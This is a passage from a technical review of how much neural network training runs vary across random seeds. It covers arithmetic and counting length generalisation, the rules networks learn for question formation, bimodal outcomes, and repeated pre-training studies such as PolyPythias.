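The failures in addition look different from those in question formation. Excluding two runs with accuracy near zero, over 90% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit. These networks seem to have learned to add but make occasional mistakes, whereas a question-formation network with 0% accuracy consistently applies a different rule. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so small differences in per-digit accuracy can greatly change the share of sums solved. If errors are independent, a network that gets 99.9% of digits right solves about 90% of 100-digit sums, and one that gets 99% right solves about 37%.

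Networks with 268 million weights varied about as much from run to run as smaller ones did. Their accuracy on long sums was higher than the smaller networks' with two position encodings and lower with two others.

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition with up to 16 digits. They also trained some of them on two easier tasks with up to 32 digits, adding without carrying and marking where carries occur. Networks trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but some of those trained on all three tasks could add numbers of up to 32 digits. Training alongside an unrelated task, copying the first number, didn't help, so seeing longer inputs isn't enough.

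Only some of the five seeds succeeded, although all were trained on the same data. Accuracy on up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed high, but accuracy on 17 to 32 digits fluctuated strongly during training, much like OOD accuracy in question formation. Similarly, a network can fit the training data with either a procedure that works for all lengths or one that works only up to 16 digits.

Cai and colleagues also measured how much addition depends on each attention head, by replacing the head's output with its average and recording how much accuracy fell. They then did the same for subtraction, a related task. At checkpoints where addition worked better on long numbers, the two tasks tended to depend on the same heads. The fluctuations may therefore come from the network gaining and losing a procedure that both tasks use, but the evidence is only a correlation.

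The size of the variation depends on how far the test goes beyond the training data. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) gives an example from seven seeds of a recurrent network with attention.

| Sequence length | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (familiar) | 98.8% | 0.6 points |
| 80 | 69.2% | 22.4 points |
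| 160 | 33.3% | 16.3 points |
| 320 | 22.9% | 5.6 points |

Seeds differ most where some runs still succeed and others already fail. A modified attention mechanism reduced the standard deviation across seeds at length 80 to 8.3 points but hardly changed the mean, which was 70.8%. The two weakest seeds improved, while several of the stronger ones got worse.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

With 15 runs it is hard to see whether results form clusters. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on addition and 250 on counting. In the addition task, training sums had up to 35 digits and test sums had 40. In the counting task, a network receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60.

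They changed either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer. Every run of the smallest networks failed on the longer sums. As layers or heads were added, highly successful runs appeared abruptly, at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers. An appendix lists two-layer networks among the most clearly bimodal, so the exact depth at which this happens is uncertain. On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width failed at length 60 despite near-perfect accuracy at length 30.

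Beyond the minimum size, the share of successful runs changed gradually. If a share $s$ of runs succeeds with average accuracy $a$, and the rest have average accuracy $f$, the overall mean is

$$\text{mean}=s\,a+(1-s)\,f.$$

The table gives an invented example in which failed runs score 0%.

| Network | Successful runs | Their average accuracy | Overall mean | Typical single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
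| Small | 30% | 70% | 21% | Fails |
| Medium | 45% | 75% | 34% | Fails |
| Large | 55% | 80% | 44% | Succeeds |
| Largest | 70% | 85% | 60% | Succeeds |

Someone who trained one typical network of each size would see accuracy jump from 0% to 80% between the medium and large networks, even though the chance of success rose by only ten percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on addition tasks, counting a run as successful if its accuracy passed 20%. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs rose more smoothly.

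Comparing single runs can also hide such a change or make it appear reversed. If 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, comparing one run at each size will show a jump from failure to success 36% of the time, a drop from success to failure 16% of the time, and no change 48% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues measured how abrupt each seed's curve was across sizes. Let $y_i$ be the accuracy at size $i$ and $I$ the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. The two measures are

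$$\text{linearity}=\frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}},\qquad \text{breakthroughness}=\frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

For accuracies of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, both linearity and breakthroughness equal 4. For 0, 1, 2, 98 and 100%, linearity falls to about 2, while breakthroughness rises to about 63 because it uses the median step, which doesn't depend on the size of the one large step. On the same task, some seeds gave smooth curves and others gave sudden breakthroughs. A seed's starting weights at one model size are unrelated to those at another, so this doesn't mean that a seed has a characteristic curve.

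These results bear on a dispute about why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. One side holds that a certain size makes an ability possible, and the other that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump. Zhao and colleagues find a minimum size, but the jump in a typical run can come at a larger size. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters either, since those on the addition task remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst token of each answer. On the counting task the clusters were less distinct, and where about a quarter of runs failed, the failures formed only a broad bump.

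Results on the counting task also show how a change in the success rate can make larger networks seem worse. As four-layer networks became wider, their mean accuracy first fell and then rose. The mean among successful runs (those with at least 50% accuracy) rose throughout, so the initial fall in the overall mean came from a temporary drop in the share of runs that succeeded.

Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. Zhao and colleagues trained the networks until they converged on familiar lengths, for at most 10,000 steps on counting and 30,000 on addition. In the grammar experiments, OOD accuracy often rises long after the network has converged on the training distribution. Longer training would show whether the runs in the lower cluster are permanent failures or just slow.

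### Question formation with 80 seeds

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the question-formation experiment with 80 seeds per dataset and 600,000 steps, twice as many as Qin and colleagues used. They again varied the share of centre-embedded sentences among the copied statements.

| Centre-embedded share of copies | Qin and colleagues, 50 seeds | Zhao and colleagues, 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule | Clusters at both 0% and 100% |
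| 99% | Hierarchical rule much less likely | – |
| 90% | Stable runs split between the rules | Most runs at 100%, some at 0% |
| 10% | – | Some runs at 0%, others at 80% to 100% |
| 1% | Consistently 0% | – |

The two results for 100% are compatible. Qin and colleagues reported medians, which can hide a minority of runs that follow the linear rule, and the newer histograms show such runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these runs may occur because the copies lacked diversity, but they didn't test this by varying diversity.

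The results at lower shares are harder to reconcile. In the newer experiment, mean OOD accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80% when the centre-embedded share reached 10%. At least four-fifths of those runs must be in the upper cluster, because the other cluster is at 0%. Yet in Qin and colleagues' runs, the hierarchical rule was already much less likely at a share of 99%.

Longer training is a plausible reason, since it gives more runs time to leave the linear rule. Using medians may also have exaggerated the earlier drop, and the generated sentences may differ. The newer runs' accuracy at step 300,000 would help separate these explanations, although their learning rate at that step was higher than at the end of a planned 300,000-step run.

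The number of layers also affected the results. With 90% centre-embedded copies, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy, while six-layer networks formed two, near 0% and 100%. The two clusters remained when performance was measured by loss instead of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that three-layer networks lack the capacity to apply either rule systematically. Training curves would show whether the three-layer networks had settled around 70% or were still fluctuating.

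### A pretrained model with a new top layer

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, to study a larger model without pre-training it many times. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, which turns vectors into word probabilities, to random values. They then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For the model with 0.5 billion weights, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

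When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four options. When the questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. At the 10% mixture, the loss on the answers also formed two clusters. As in the grammar experiments, the training loss did not separate the two groups, and its distribution had a single smooth peak.

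The two clusters differ mainly in whether the model gives a valid answer letter, not in the model's knowledge. The original model could already answer such questions, so the experiment also measures how a model recovers a lost ability. All 80 runs started with the same pretrained weights below the top layer, which makes them more like McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models than like 80 separately trained language models.

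The model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher in every run at the 10% mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, which could account for part of the difference. The larger model's runs also formed two clusters at lower shares of MMLU data. The main text reports 80 runs of this model per mixture, while the appendix reports 20.

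### Repeated pre-training runs

Training language models from scratch with several seeds is a more direct test, but it takes a lot of compute. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps on a 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into training batches.

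Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across seeds, except for two of the ten largest models. Both outliers had spikes in their training loss, so their problems could be detected without an OOD test, unlike those of the grammar networks.

Similar averages can hide different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

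$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. They may be unsure about many questions, so this disagreement isn't evidence that they follow different rules.

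van der Wal and colleagues also used Hu and colleagues' method of sorting checkpoints into states. The two outliers left the usual route before their scores dropped. However, a reliable prediction of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computing time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of five of these ten seeds at each size. Their measure for two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, is

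$$d(\theta,\theta')=\sum_s p_\theta(s)\log\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)},$$

where $s$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If one gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%, it is 0.37.

The differences between the models barely changed for the first 16 steps, then shrank until about step 256 as the models learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models began to use context, the differences grew while their loss continued to fall. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended about as different from each other as they had started. The pattern was similar on BLiMP, a large set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

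Increasing size therefore reduced disagreement in these models, at least up to 410 million weights, but made little difference to Zhou and colleagues' addition networks. The results are compatible because the first concerns ordinary text and the second concerns sums longer than any in training.

In other repeated runs, the amount of variation depends on the measure. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of only about 0.008 between five models with 300 million weights, and nearly as much variation when only the starting weights or only the data order changed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even with a fixed data order, although its measure of text prediction was relatively stable. Some benchmarks have few questions, so part of the difference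 in accuracy may be sampling noise.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial bracket strings helps a language model. Across three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, average accuracy on general tasks differed by 0.5 points and BLiMP accuracy by 1.6. The effect of the bracket training on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit. These differences are tiny compared with the gap between 0% and 100% in question formation.

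### Delayed grammar in pre-training

Muckatira and colleagues found that language models improve on phrases they have seen in training before they improve on unseen ones. They took their test pairs from BLiMP. In the pair "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the relevant phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as seen if either phrase appears anywhere in the text used for the 2,000 training steps, so some pairs count as seen before the model has reached their phrase. This would tend to make the measured lag between seen and unseen pairs too small.

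The table gives the lag for each seed of the model with 60 million weights. The lag is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on seen pairs and reaching it on unseen pairs.

| Grammatical phrase | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this sketch" | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| "Paula references" | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| "students perform" | 300 | 900 | Not reached |
| "The mushroom went" | 500 | 600 | 500 |
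| "There is soon to" | 500 | 400 | 400 |

The lag is positive in every completed case, but for some phenomena it varies several-fold between seeds. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart. The first phenomenon had only 127 unseen pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so noise could easily move a threshold crossing to another checkpoint.

Word frequency may be a simpler explanation for the lag than exposure to exact phrases. Phrases that occur in web text tend to contain more common words, which a model may learn to use sooner. The random splits that Muckatira and colleagues used as a check matched the number of pairs but not the frequency of their words. Comparing seen and unseen phrases made of equally common words would distinguish between the two explanations.

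The results are weak evidence of how often a seed fails to generalise. The researchers used three seeds at one model size, and used the models with 35 million and 130 million weights only as checks. They also narrowed BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs to six by dropping, among others, those on which the model never reached 80%. This was reasonable for measuring a delay, but it removed many of the cases in which generalisation failed. The one missing entry in the table might be a permanent failure or a run that needed more than 2,000 steps.

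### Where the evidence at scale is missing

None of these pre-training studies repeats the central grammar experiment at scale. That would require training many large models from scratch on data that fit two rules, then testing each model on examples where the rules give different answers. Ordinary text contains sentences that favour the correct grammatical rule, so similar benchmark scores don't show that large models would agree if those sentences were missing.

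The number of runs is another limitation. If one run in five has an unusual outcome, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $0.8^n$.

| Runs of one model | Example | Chance of missing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 51% |
| 8 | 1.3 billion weights, *Physics of Language Models* | 17% |
| 10 | Up to 410 million weights, van der Wal and colleagues | 11% |
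| 80 | Question formation, Zhao and colleagues | Below 0.00001% |

Not all of the larger sets of runs are public. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that Madaan and colleagues trained ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights from different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each, but did not release the checkpoints.

It is also unknown whether large models swing between rules during pre-training. Researchers could do a first check without new training by using the *PolyPythias* checkpoints, 154 from each of 50 runs. They could test every checkpoint on individual BLiMP phenomena, calculate total variation and see whether the final scores form clusters. This would cover models of up to 410 million weights, but it couldn't show what happens when the training text leaves the choice of rule open.
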